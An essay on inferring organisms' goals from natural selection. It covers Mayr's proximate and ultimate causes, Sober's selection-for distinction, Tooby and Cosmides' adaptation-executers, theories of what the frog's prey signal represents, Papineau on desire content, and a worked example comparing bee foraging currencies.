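# Inferring an Organism's Goals from Natural Selection: Gene Propagation, Immediate Drives and the Choice between Them

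## What it means to say that an organism has a goal

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common when they help their bearers to reproduce. It has shaped every living thing, so biologists often describe organisms as if they all had one goal, spreading their genes. But an animal seems from its behaviour to have other goals, such as finding food, keeping warm, avoiding predators and courting mates. Philosophers of biology, psychologists, economists and behavioural ecologists (biologists who study how behaviour contributes to survival and reproduction) have had to work out how the two descriptions fit together, and they disagree on some points.

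A person who eats a spoonful of honey might be doing so to taste something sweet, to get sugar, to get the energy in the sugar, to stay alive, to have children, or to leave copies of the genes that built their tongue and brain. These possible goals differ in their level of abstraction, meaning how far each is from the immediate stimulus of honey on the tongue. All six fit the evolutionary history of the behavior. Ancestors who liked sweet things ate more sugar, got more energy, survived a little more often and raised more children, who inherited the genes behind the liking. We therefore cannot tell from this history alone which of the six is the person's goal.

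### Fitness, and the difference between how and why

Fitness is an organism's expected rate of reproducing (van Hateren, 2015, *Extensive fitness and human cooperation*). If lightning kills one of two identical twins in childhood, the twins had the same fitness even though only one left descendants. If fitness meant actual reproductive success, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition. Inclusive fitness is a wider measure that also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related.

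An ultimate explanation of a trait gives the reason selection favoured it, while a proximate explanation describes how the trait works in the living organism. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made this distinction standard in a 1961 paper, and Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) reassess it in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*. Mayr's example was bird migration. Part of the proximate explanation is that day length affects the concentration of a hormone in a bird's brain, which helps time its departure. The ultimate explanation is that birds that migrated had an advantage over birds that stayed. Mayr thought that many heated arguments about "the cause" of something in biology were between people who had answered different questions. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the scientific study of animal behaviour, made a finer division by asking four questions about any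 behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved from earlier forms. The first two questions are proximate in Mayr's sense, and the last two are ultimate.

Explaining a person's desire for honey by its taste therefore does not contradict explaining it by the scarcity of sugar in the past. The implications for goals are less obvious, because they depend on how Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes is read. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* lists several readings, which it takes from Vromen. On one, proximate and ultimate causes are nearby and distant parts of a single causal chain. On another, they answer different questions, about how and why. If taste and gene copies are links in one chain, it makes sense to ask which link the person is after. If they answer different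 questions, they conflict only when somebody offers both as accounts of what the person wants.

The word "for" can also mislead, as when we say that a person eats honey "for" reproduction. Children the person may have in ten years cannot cause them to eat honey today. A mechanism in the person's body does that, and it exists because of the children their ancestors had long ago.

Proximate and ultimate explanations are harder to separate than the migration example suggests. Laland and colleagues point to the peacock's tail, which evolved because peahens preferred it. This preference is a proximate mechanism in the peahen, but it is also the source of selection on males, and it evolved in response to variation among them. In such cases, what one animal seeks is part of the ultimate explanation of another animal's body.

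### What selection favoured a trait for

Organisms live or die with all their traits at once, so a trait can spread because it was useful or because it came along with one that was. The philosopher Elliott Sober separated these possibilities in 1984 using a child's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of several sizes and a stack of discs, with smaller holes in each lower disc. When someone shakes it, the smallest balls end up at the bottom. In the version that Luque (2016) describes in *From Toys to Games*, the smallest balls are also the green ones. Sober writes that "'selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects" (reprinted on the blog Hodges' Model, 2017). In the toy, there has been selection *of* green balls, because they ended up at the bottom, but selection *for* small size only, because size, not color, let them through.

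Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* that when two traits always occur together, there is no way to tell which of them selection favoured. A breeder knows which trait the breeding is meant to improve, but nature has no breeder. The toy seems to answer this objection, because its holes sort balls by size without having a mind. The objection is harder to answer when the two traits never separate, because the answer then depends on claims about what would have happened if they had.

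Sober's distinction rules out some candidates in the honey example. Wild honey is golden and sticky as well as sugary, so ancestors with a sweet tooth ate many golden, sticky things, but we need not suppose that selection favoured the sweet tooth for that reason. The distinction cannot decide among the six answers, because sugar, energy, survival and offspring each bring about the next, unlike colour and size in the toy. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, makes the point with a sequence in which a behaviour *b* produces a result *g*, and *g* produces a further consequence *c*. If *c* raised fitness, then so did *g*, since *g* brought about *c*. Choosing one effect in the sequence as "the" function of a trait is partly a matter of convention, and Okasha suspects that the same is true of "the" goal.

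Fitness is awkward to place at the top of such a chain. Sober argued that an organism's overall fitness causes nothing, and compared it to life expectancy, which summarizes the diseases and accidents that kill people but does not itself kill anyone. Similarly, selection favoured a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, and adding that the taste was favoured "for its fitness" does not name a further property of it.

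Luque objects that the toy leaves out reproduction, and proposes a computer game instead. The game starts with one blue ball and one red ball. In each generation, every blue ball adds two copies of itself, every red ball adds one, and no ball dies. Blue therefore triples while red doubles, so the ratio of blue to red grows by a factor of 3/2 each time, and by the sixth generation there are 243 blue balls and 32 red. This is natural selection even though nothing is filtered out. A liking for sugar could have spread in the same way among people who never starved, provided that those who had it raised slightly more children.

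### Three questions about one behaviour

Discussions of an organism's goal often treat three questions as one: what selection favoured, what the organism represents and pursues, and what it would do in a new environment. An example that Okasha takes from the philosopher Larry Wright shows how they differ. Some freshwater plankton change their depth over the course of the day. Wright held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the animal roughly constant, and that experimenters can establish this by moving artificial lamps. The movement benefits the animal in a different way, which Wright thought was by providing a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, which also varies with the light.

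If Okasha is right, selection favoured staying away from predators. The plankton's movement follows light, though, so under a lamp they will go where the light is right even if predators are there. The lamp experiment does not settle whether anything inside a plankter represents a target level of light, because a simple reflex might produce the same movements.

Knowing what goal an organism represents doesn't automatically tell us how it will behave in new environments. If two people both want sugar but only one believes that a diet drink contains it, they will behave differently in front of the same fridge. Conversely, an organism that represents nothing still has definite dispositions, which an experimenter can map by changing its surroundings.

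### As-if goals and represented goals

Biologists routinely explain behaviour as though the animal had reasons. In such explanations, female rats kill malformed pups because they know the pups will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them, and worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha calls this habit agential thinking, and it extends well beyond animals. In a review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Wilson mentions cactus spines, which one can treat as the strategy of a plant whose goal is to survive.

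A cactus can be said to have a goal without having plans. Okasha holds that a honeybee's nervous system is too simple, and its egg-eating too rigid, for the bee to have literal desires about the queen. The bee has an as-if goal, a quantity that its behaviour looks designed to increase, whether or not anything in the bee represents it. Economists treat people similarly. If a shopper's choices are consistent (someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums also prefers apples to plums), the economist can treat the shopper as maximizing a quantity called utility, without assuming anything about what goes on in the shopper's head.

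A represented goal is an outcome that is encoded inside the organism and guides its behaviour. In the simplest case, one inner state represents the target, and the organism compares that target with current conditions and acts to remove any difference. The representation need not be conscious.

Outward behaviour is a poor guide to whether an organism has a goal. *Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders, seem to scan the ground before taking long detours around obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way. Experiments traced this apparent planning to a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in the spider's field of view. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a more telling test. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make that food unattractive to it. The food was guiding the rat's behaviour if it now stops pressing, whereas a rat that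 continues is acting from habit. Dickinson also required the animal to learn which action causes which reward, a requirement Okasha considers too strict. Okasha doubts that anyone will produce a complete list of behavioural criteria, and allows that there may be no sharp line between real goals and as-if ones, but insists that there are clear cases of each.

Okasha argues that as-if goals add something to the familiar notion of a trait's function, because a function belongs to a single trait whereas a goal belongs to the whole organism. Talk of goals therefore presupposes what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single end, enhancing its fitness. This condition isn't always met. The liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass each evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may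 eat it and so allow the fluke to complete its life cycle. The ant forages for its own benefit, but its climbing benefits the fluke, so a biologist who treated all of this behaviour as the ant's strategy would misunderstand it.

Wilson accepts the idea but doubts that it can settle much. Human beings have many conflicting aims and still count as agents. If unity comes in degrees, biologists can't use the test to find the exact point at which to stop treating the organism as the agent. This seems right, though it matters little for extreme cases such as the infected ant.

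The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2019) raises a different objection in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*. He argues that Okasha asks whether it is accurate to describe organisms as agents with goals, when the better question is whether the description yields predictions. Population biologists accept treating the number of rabbits as a continuous quantity, although there are no fractional rabbits. To predict a trait, a biologist often works out its optimum, which makes sense only relative to an agent with a goal. The biologist can do this without assuming that the real trait is at its optimum.

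Fitness therefore has a good claim to be an organism's as-if goal, though this doesn't tell us what the person with the honey wants. Its defenders openly state reservations. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* calls the idea that selection makes organisms look designed to maximize fitness an incredibly useful approximation. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, concede that other quantities, such as offspring number, accurately predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of mathematical models. They keep inclusive fitness because they think social biology would be more or less impossible without it. According to Wilson, Okasha finds no general theoretical proof that selection maximizes fitness and thinks the case has to rest on evidence about particular traits.

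### Adaptation-executers and the chess program

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), two founders of evolutionary psychology, gave the best-known answer to that remaining question in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." They argue that selection acted on past generations and built mechanisms that living individuals inherited. These mechanisms, together with input from the surroundings, produce behaviour. Selection does not adjust an individual's behaviour to suit its current situation. Behaviour often does suit the circumstances, but only because the mechanisms worked in similar circumstances before.

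Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. What they call a "fitness teleologist" asks how Susan is increasing her fitness by doing so. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanisms, if any, produce a human liking for salt, and how those mechanisms matched the body's need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. They do not deny that people and animals have goals. They think some evolved mechanisms probably work by seeking goals, but these are goals like "stay warm" or "protect your infant".

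They go further and suggest that no computational system could have a goal such as "have as many offspring as possible". This looks too strong, because anyone who understands the phrase can adopt it as an aim, however badly they carry it out. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a mechanism cannot guide behavior by an animal's eventual number of descendants, because the animal cannot sense that number as it can sense warmth or sweetness.

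Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the thesis to taste buds in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He separates a taste bud's cause, shape, consequences and meaning. The cause is a long run of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. The shape, the only one of the four present in the taste bud itself, is a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reinforcement circuitry, so it makes its owner want more of the same food. The consequence in a rich country today may be overeating, poorer health and fewer children, the reverse of its effect on those ancestors. The meaning of eating chocolate is up to the person eating it. Yudkowsky adds that nobody deliberately maximizing inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless starving. That is an exaggeration, since one cookie barely affects a well-fed person's fitness, but the point holds for diets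 as a whole. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients might be expected to start finding lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. The wiki attributes their continued taste for cheeseburgers to a mismatch between the environment that shaped the taste and the one in which people now eat.

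Some readers think the contrast between maximizing fitness and executing adaptations is confused. They compare organisms to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. All Deep Blue did was execute instructions, and that was how it maximized the expected value of its position. Likewise, they argue, organisms maximize expected fitness by executing adaptations. On this view, Tooby and Cosmides make the mistake Mayr warned about, treating an explanation of how organisms behave as a rival to an explanation of why. These readers do not see cheeseburgers as a counterexample, because an organism can fail when the expectations built into it no longer match the world, just as Deep Blue could lose because it could not look far enough ahead.

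The objectors are right that "executes" and "maximizes" do not exclude each other, although the slogan, read literally, suggests that they do. But the comparison with Deep Blue counts against the conclusion they draw from it. The program computed a score for each position it considered and chose moves that led to high scores, so the value of the position was a goal represented in code that a programmer could point to. Tooby and Cosmides are confident that no evolved mechanism contains anything comparable for fitness. Even Deep Blue's score was a stand-in for winning, which was what its makers cared about. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, and nobody changed the program, it would still try to give checkmate. The position score therefore corresponds to sweetness or warmth, and winning corresponds to fitness.

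The word "expected" raises a second difficulty. If an organism's expectations are defined as whatever would make its behaviour maximize expected fitness, then even a person who uses contraception for life is maximizing it, and no behaviour could count against the theory. The objectors can avoid this by fixing the expectations in advance as the average conditions of the ancestral environment. Behaviour could then count against their theory, but it would be nearly the same as Tooby and Cosmides' claim that organisms do what would have worked for their ancestors, and the remaining disagreement would be mostly about wording.

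A creature with fitness as its goal would still respond differently to new information than one with sweetness as its goal. On learning that sweet food no longer increased its fitness, a creature that represented fitness as its goal would change what it ate, while one whose goal was sweetness would keep eating sweet food unless the news also affected something else it wanted, such as its health.

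### Along the chain and across units

The level of a goal can vary along the causal chain from the honey on the tongue to reproduction, and it can also vary with the unit that has the goal. Gardner insists that anyone who uses optimality reasoning must specify who the agent is as well as what it is trying to achieve, because a gene, an organism and a social group may have different optima. Where the optima coincide, Gardner accepts either description. One can treat a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium as maximizing its own inclusive fitness or as part of the whole body's response to infection, and the predictions are the same. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* reports that theorists draw a related distinction: natural selection acts by changing the frequencies of genes, the units of selection, but purposive traits appear only in whole organisms, the units of adaptation, and in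 a few tightly integrated groups.

In the list of answers about the honey, "copies of genes" shifts the unit from the person to the genes. The taste, the energy, the survival and the children are all the person's own, but relatives also carry copies of the same genes. An aunt who gives the spoon to a hungry nephew loses the taste and the energy and gains no child, but the genes they share may leave more copies as a result.

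## The frog that snaps at flies: what its behaviour is aimed at

A leopard frog sits still until something small and dark moves past it. It turns its head, shoots out its tongue and swallows whatever the tongue hits. In a pond this is usually an insect, but a frog will also snap at a pellet. The frog raises the same question as the person with the honey, in a simpler form. A person can report wanting something sweet, but we have to infer a frog's goal, if it has one, from its nervous system, behaviour or history.

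Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues described the frog's visual system in 1959, and philosophers have used it as an example ever since. In the simplified version that Artiga (2011) gives in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, the frog's eye picks out dark shadows moving at a certain distance and speed. It cannot distinguish a fly from a bee or a pellet that casts the same kind of shadow. The shadow produces a brain state that directs the tongue. In real frogs, according to Bergman (2021) in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, several visual cues can trigger the snap, and the strike varies with the prey's distance and angle. But apart from some simple habituation, a frog cannot learn new ways to tell prey from other things.

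In *Is Representation Rife?*, the philosopher David Papineau points out how isolated this mechanism is. One visual channel guides the frog's prey-catching, another steers it around obstacles, and a third makes it jump away from looming threats. Damage to the visual system can remove some of these abilities and leave others intact. So the signal from a small dark object either makes the frog turn its head and snap its tongue or has no effect.

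The frog may be aiming at flies, food, or small dark moving things. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its brain state means "fly there" or "food there", but not if it means "small dark moving thing there". Philosophers call what a state means its content. Strictly, the question of content is about perception, but in the frog it can hardly be separated from the question about goals. The signal only ever prompts snapping, so we can read it as an instruction to snap as well as a report of what is there.

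Most philosophers in this debate accept some version of teleosemantics, the theory that a state's content depends on why selection favoured that state or the mechanism behind it. The theory allows for error. A diseased heart that fails to pump blood still has the function of pumping it, and a signal can likewise have the function of marking flies even when no fly is present.

### Features that always occurred together

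Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue against teleosemantics in 1990. Suppose that in ancestral ponds every fly was a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing was a fly. Every snap at one was then also a snap at the other, with the same benefits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Karen Neander states Fodor's general principle that if a behaviour is adaptive in the presence of one feature, and a second feature reliably goes with the first, then the behaviour is equally adaptive in the presence of the second. We could call the frog's mechanism a fly detector or a detector of small dark moving things. Fodor concluded that if content depends on which description we choose, it is not a natural fact about the frog.

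The standard reply uses Sober's distinction between the effects a trait was selected for and those that merely accompanied them. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so selection favoured hearts for pumping. Two features can always occur together and still differ in what they cause. Fodor then turned to features that necessarily occur together, such as having three sides and having three angles. Neander answers that if two such features have different causal powers, they can play different roles in selection, and if they have the same powers, they are arguably one feature under two names.

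Applied to the frog, the reply usually relies on two hypothetical cases. If the dark specks in the pond had been pellets, the mechanism would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. The philosopher Kim Sterelny concluded from this kind of reasoning that the frog's state means "fly". But Ruth Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro used the same reasoning to reach "food", because if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to catch something that was. The philosophers Goode and Griffiths pointed out in 1995 that one more step leads to "fitness-enhancing thing". Artiga notes that the same step is available for every representation in every animal, so all of them would mean the same thing. This is how "spread your genes" can come to look like the goal of everything an animal does.

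Goode and Griffiths thought the what-ifs go wrong because they compare properties at different levels of explanation. We can ask whether selection favoured a polar bear's coat for being warm or for being heavy, but it makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured it for being warm or for enhancing fitness, since warmth is how the coat enhances fitness. They accepted that the frog's state could mean "fitness-enhancing thing" in population genetics, "fly" in ecology and "small dark moving thing" in neuroanatomy. Artiga objects that this makes the frog's perception depend on who is studying it, which is close to Fodor's original claim.

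Artiga's own diagnosis seems better. Sober's test separates causes from properties that came along with them. It changes one property and checks whether the outcome stays the same, as it does when we repaint the balls in the toy. The test can't pick out one property of the flies because all the candidates were causes. If flies had been poisonous, pale or empty of nutrients, the frogs would have died out or evolved a different detector.

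### The whole chain was favoured

Neander had made a similar point in 1995 with an invented history of a gene in antelopes. The gene alters the shape of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, so that it takes up more oxygen. This lets the antelopes move to higher ground, where they find richer pasture in summer. The better diet makes them more resistant to disease, more vigorous in escaping predators and more attractive to mates, so they survive and reproduce more often. It is correct to say that selection favoured the new haemoglobin for taking up oxygen, but also correct to say that selection favoured it for reaching high pasture or for any of the later effects, since none of these is a mere side effect like the thumping of the heart.

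The frog's detector has a history of the same form. It responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which gave it nutrients, which helped it survive and reproduce. This problem, unlike Fodor's, does not require that flies and dark specks always went together. Even in a pond full of drifting dirt, responding to specks and getting fed would both have been among the reasons the detector spread. Okasha found the same difficulty with functions in general.

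So the phrase "selected for" doesn't pick out one content, and a theory needs a further rule. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* divides that rule's task into two parts, using the dragonfly as an example. Dragonflies have a set of neurons that fire only when a target about one or two degrees across, roughly a finger's width at arm's length, moves in a particular direction. When they fire, the dragonfly swerves to intercept the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. Suppose for simplicity that the prey is always a mosquito.

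Horizontal indeterminacy concerns the causal path that leads to the firing. The mosquito reflects light, the light makes a pattern on the dragonfly's retina, and the pattern sets off the neurons. Since such patterns usually came from mosquitoes, we could explain why the neurons evolved by saying that they signal either the pattern or something further out. Vertical indeterminacy remains even after we settle on the object in the air. That object is a mosquito, but it is also small, nutritious and free of poison, and all of these properties helped make it worth catching. The later steps in Neander's chain reappear here as properties of the prey, which fills the stomach, supplies nutrients and aids reproduction.

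### Rival rules for the frog

Under Millikan's rule, a signal's content depends on what uses the signal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover, and what the slap means depends on what has to be true for diving to help them. In the frog, the user is the system that controls the strike. When striking helped to preserve that system in the past, there was food where the tongue landed, so the content is "frog food there", and a snap at a pellet is a mistake. The signal need not be reliable, as long as food was there often enough for the benefit of the catches to outweigh the losses from the misses. The rule also seems to deal with the horizontal problem, since a pattern of light on the retina does not nourish a frog.

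The vertical problem is harder for Millikan, because a successful meal also requires that the fly carry no infection and that no crow be nearby. Millikan can leave out conditions that never vary with the signal, such as gravity, but the presence of infections and crows does vary. Neander's example is a male hoverfly chasing a female. Such chases contributed to later generations only when the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs that hatched into fertile offspring. If the content includes all these conditions, then, according to Neander (quoted by Bergman), a male who pursues a female that a bat is about to eat has misrepresented her.

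Neander's rule instead assigns content according to what the detector responds to. Selection can only favour dispositions that some ancestors had, and no frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. Ancestral frogs did have a disposition to respond to small, dark, moving things, so that is the content, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is seeing the world correctly and working as it should. A frog can still make mistakes, since one with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, which are not small, dark specks. Neander adds that this kind of content suits the science of vision, which explains how animals register the visible surfaces of things before anything hidden behind them.

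The horizontal problem is the difficult one here, because the detector responds to light on the retina at least as directly as it responds to the speck. Neander answers that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the speck, and not the other way round. According to Bergman, many critics think this fails. One reason for doubt is that responding to specks was itself a means of getting food, so the chain of means and ends does not obviously stop at the speck. Neander can avoid extending the chain to food only by insisting that the frog does not respond to food as such.

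Nicholas Agar proposed in 1993 that we need not choose between food and small, dark, moving things as what the frog's state represents. In his view, it represents small, dark, moving food, which combines the properties responsible for the state's selection. The frog is therefore mistaken when it snaps at a pellet, which isn't food. This proposal gives a single answer, but only by including every property in dispute. Artiga objects that the same approach, applied consistently, would make the dragonfly's neurons represent a black, non-poisonous, nutritious, fitness-enhancing mosquito, and that no scientist describes them this way.

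Artiga first applies Millikan's rule, which picks out all the properties of the prey needed to explain why the strike used to succeed, and then selects the property that best explains why the others occur together. Cystic fibrosis explains why a patient has both inflamed lungs and reduced fertility, but neither symptom explains the disease or the other symptom. Similarly, being a mosquito explains why the dragonfly's prey is small, winged and nutritious, but being small does not explain why it is nutritious. The dragonfly's neurons therefore represent a mosquito, and the frog's state represents a fly. On this account, toads that snap at pellets and bits of cardboard do so because they falsely represent a fly. The rule also gives a reason not to say that the frog represents a "fitness-enhancing thing", since enhancing fitness does not explain why something has wings.

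This solution is neat, but it depends heavily on what the dragonfly's ancestors ate. Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, and none of these kinds explains the properties of the rest. Artiga accepts that the content is then something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", which "bug" fairly approximates. So two populations of dragonflies with identical neurons would perceive different things if their ancestors had eaten different prey. Any theory that ties content to history has consequences of this kind, though this one seems especially unrelated to anything the dragonfly can do.

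Bergman draws a different lesson from the dispute. The participants disagree both about the rules and about which answer a good rule should give, so they have no agreed result against which to test one. Yet every serious candidate for what the frog represents lies somewhere between "speck" and "food". Bergman thinks the best explanation of this pattern is that the frog's state has no single content within that range. When the state occurs, a speck is more likely to be present than food, so reading the state as "speck" makes the frog right more often. But being right is worth more if the state means "food", because a frog gains more on average from food than from a speck that might be a pellet.

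Bergman (2021) compared this to vagueness. "Bald" has no exact boundary, yet people use it successfully, and it certainly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) concludes that the two are probably different kinds of phenomenon, but keeps the main claim. In the later account, each content is a separate standard for how far and in what respect a present snap resembles the snaps that fed the frog's ancestors. A snap at a pellet is correct in one respect, because the pellet is a speck, but incorrect in another, because it isn't an insect.

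The answer would be more definite for a frog that was better at learning. Suppose that a frog could learn to ignore any speck that followed the pop of a pellet gun, because swallowing pellets was unpleasant. If its brain state meant only "speck", the frog would fail to register a real speck each time it held back, so learning would have made it worse at seeing. Bergman thinks it more natural to say that the state meant "fly" or "something edible" all along, and that the frog had become better at recognizing it. The argument isn't conclusive, because the content might simply change as the frog learned, as Peter Schulte suggested to Bergman. But it does suggest a relevant experiment. Real frogs have a very limited ability to learn, so they give little reason to prefer "fly" or "something edible" to "speck".

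### The kimu and the red flag

In 1992 the philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show how far a theory like Millikan's can depart from common sense. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a certain brain state in response to red. The kimu with the mutation enjoy this state, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun. They thereby escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Living kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one.

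On Millikan's rule, the kimu's brain state means something like "no snorf this way", because that was the condition under which climbing helped kimus. Millikan accepts that, on this rule, nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Carolyn Price defends this result on the ground that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than looking at a sunrise. On Neander's rule, the state means "red", because the mechanism responds to red, and the link between red and safety is only background history that explains why the mechanism spread.

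The other rules give less clear results. Agar's would presumably yield "red and free of snorf". Artiga's picks, from the conditions that made the climb succeed, the one that best explains the others. That is probably being on high ground, since the snorf hunt in the valley, so the kimu would represent hilltops, which neither side had in mind. Bergman can say that the state has several contents, and uses the kimu to show why intuitions conflict. We want content to make sense of behaviour, which favours safety, but also to match what the animal can discriminate, which favours red.

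Pietroski also proposed a test. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly go and join them. This result is compatible with all of the rules. They differ on whether the kimu have made a mistake, and the experiment cannot show that they have. It does show which description predicts behaviour better. Someone who knew only that the kimu represent safety would wrongly expect them to stay away from the flag, while someone who knew that they respond to red would predict correctly. The safety reading explains why the mechanism exists and when following it will benefit the animal. But when an animal is in surroundings that its ancestors never met, the lower reading, which describes what it responds to, is better for predicting what it will do. The same ambiguity arises for trained AI systems, which a later section discusses.

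### Wanting sex and wanting children

The kimu seem to have desires as well as perceptions, and it is natural to say that they want to see red. Papineau's *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993) deals with desire directly. It defines the content of a desire as "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce", meaning the effect for which selection favoured the ability to form that desire. Selection here includes learning within a lifetime, which is how somebody can acquire a desire for ice cream. The contents of beliefs then follow from those of desires. If you want ice cream and go to the fridge, you believe whatever would have to be true for the trip to get you ice cream.

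Desires raise the same problem as the frog's snapping. A desire for sex led to sexual activity, then conception, then children, and it would not have spread without the children. If a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for, it is unclear why this desire is for sex rather than for children. Neander raises this objection, noting that someone may want sex without wanting babies. Papineau raises it too, and compares the effects of a desire to a concertina, with each fold opening on to the next.

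To explain why a desire is aimed at its first effect rather than a later one, Papineau borrows an idea from Neander about when a body part malfunctions. One function of the lungs is to get oxygen to the muscles. But if the muscles get no oxygen, the lungs may be working perfectly and the heart may be at fault. If the blood in the lungs takes up no oxygen, the lungs have failed. Oxygenating the blood is therefore the function specific to the lungs. Similarly, if sex doesn't lead to conception, the fault may lie in the sperm or eggs. Papineau holds that only a lack of sexual activity implies that sexual desire is failing to play its part, so the desire's aim is sexual activity.

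This rules out children as the desire's object, but it isn't clear that it leaves sex. A castaway alone on an island may strongly desire sex but have none, even though the desire is working properly. The desire directly makes a person choose actions they believe will lead to sex. Papineau can't appeal to the content of that belief, because the theory derives the contents of beliefs from those of desires. A similar question arises about the lungs, which oxygenate blood through pressure changes in tiny air sacs. Neander stops at the level where the part appears as a single unit in our analysis of the whole body. If we apply this to desires, the result depends on how we divide up the mind. Bergman also cites Schulte's doubts about whether Papineau has shown that desires have definite contents.

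Desires that nobody has had before are another difficulty. Neander imagines someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns. Selection cannot have favoured this desire for its effects if it has never had any. Papineau can reply that the desire's parts, such as the ideas of dancing and of trees, acquired their contents in older desires and can combine freely. Neander thinks this is a possible answer, but asks why some desires should get their content from their parts while others get it as wholes.

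Papineau also argues from behaviour that human desires stop short of gene propagation. In the 1993 chapter he imagines highly intelligent beings whose only aim is to pass on as many genes as possible. They have no separate desires for warmth, sex or chocolate, and always choose whatever their information suggests will best serve that aim. Humans are clearly different, because they keep eating chocolate after they learn that it only makes them fat and does nothing for their reproduction. This is the same test that ended the discussion of Deep Blue. It seems to be stronger evidence than the argument about malfunction because it doesn't depend on how we divide up the mind, but it shows only that fitness is not people's sole aim.

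Papineau argues that selection did not build the imaginary beings, who want only to pass on their genes, because the best way to reproduce in given circumstances is hard to work out. Modern people can sometimes do it, but most of our ancestors could not. Food, warmth and sex correlated reasonably well with reproduction in the past, and they were immediate enough for our ancestors to see how to get them. Relying on these immediate desires has drawbacks. For example, a soldier's desire to avoid injury may make him run from a fight that would have brought him valuable spoils. Papineau suggests that selection may have countered this by disposing people to believe, when a fight is unavoidable, that they will not be hurt. If this speculation is right, selection left the desire in place and distorted the belief, which would have been unnecessary in a creature that wanted only to pass on its genes.

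The frog does not easily fit Papineau's requirement for definite contents, which is a system where drives set the ends and the same information can serve different drives. Such a system needs neither language nor consciousness, and innate responses to combinations of drives and sensations would be enough. But the frog's prey signal serves only the snap. The function peculiar to the prey-catching system is catching flies, since a failure to swallow or digest them would be the fault of some other part. However, the signal also belongs to a larger system that fills the stomach, and to a still larger one that gets nutrients into the blood. Papineau concludes that the signal means "fly" relative to the first, "stomach-filler" relative to the second and "nutrient source" relative to the third. If frogs did have desires, there would be a definite answer to whether a particular frog wanted to catch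 a fly, have more nutrients in its blood or have more offspring.

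## Foraging bees: energy per second or energy per unit spent

The frog's candidate goals were described in words such as "fly" and "food", and its snapping fits several of them equally well. For a honeybee collecting nectar, biologists can write the candidate goals as formulas that give different numerical predictions. They pick a quantity the bee might be maximizing, calculate how many flowers it would then visit before flying home, and compare that number with counts from real bees. They call the quantity a currency. It stands in for fitness because joules and seconds are easier to measure than a foraging trip's contribution to future generations, which nobody can measure.

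The calculation also needs constraints, or limits on what the bee can do, such as how much energy it uses in flight and how much nectar it can hold. Under the same constraints, different currencies can predict different best behaviours, and biologists favour the currency that best predicts what the bees do. A currency found in this way is an as-if goal, because a bee could match the prediction by following a crude rule, such as leaving when its crop (the pouch in which it carries nectar) reaches a certain weight, without anything in its brain representing joules per second.

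Most of the work on bees compares two currencies. If a trip gains energy *G*, costs energy *C* and takes time *T*, its net rate is (*G* − *C*)/*T* and its efficiency is *G*/*C*. Some papers define efficiency as (*G* − *C*)/*C*, which lowers every value by exactly one and so never changes which option is best. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Gain | Cost | Time | Net rate | Efficiency |
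|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-filled crop | 50 J | 2 J | 100 s | 0.48 J/s | 25 |
| Full crop | 100 J | 5 J | 180 s | 0.53 J/s | 20 |

Filling the crop takes a bee less than twice as long as half-filling it, because the bee makes only one journey either way, but it uses more than twice as much energy, because the bee flies with a heavier load. The bee would therefore fill its crop if it maximized its net rate of energy gain, but go home early if it maximized efficiency.

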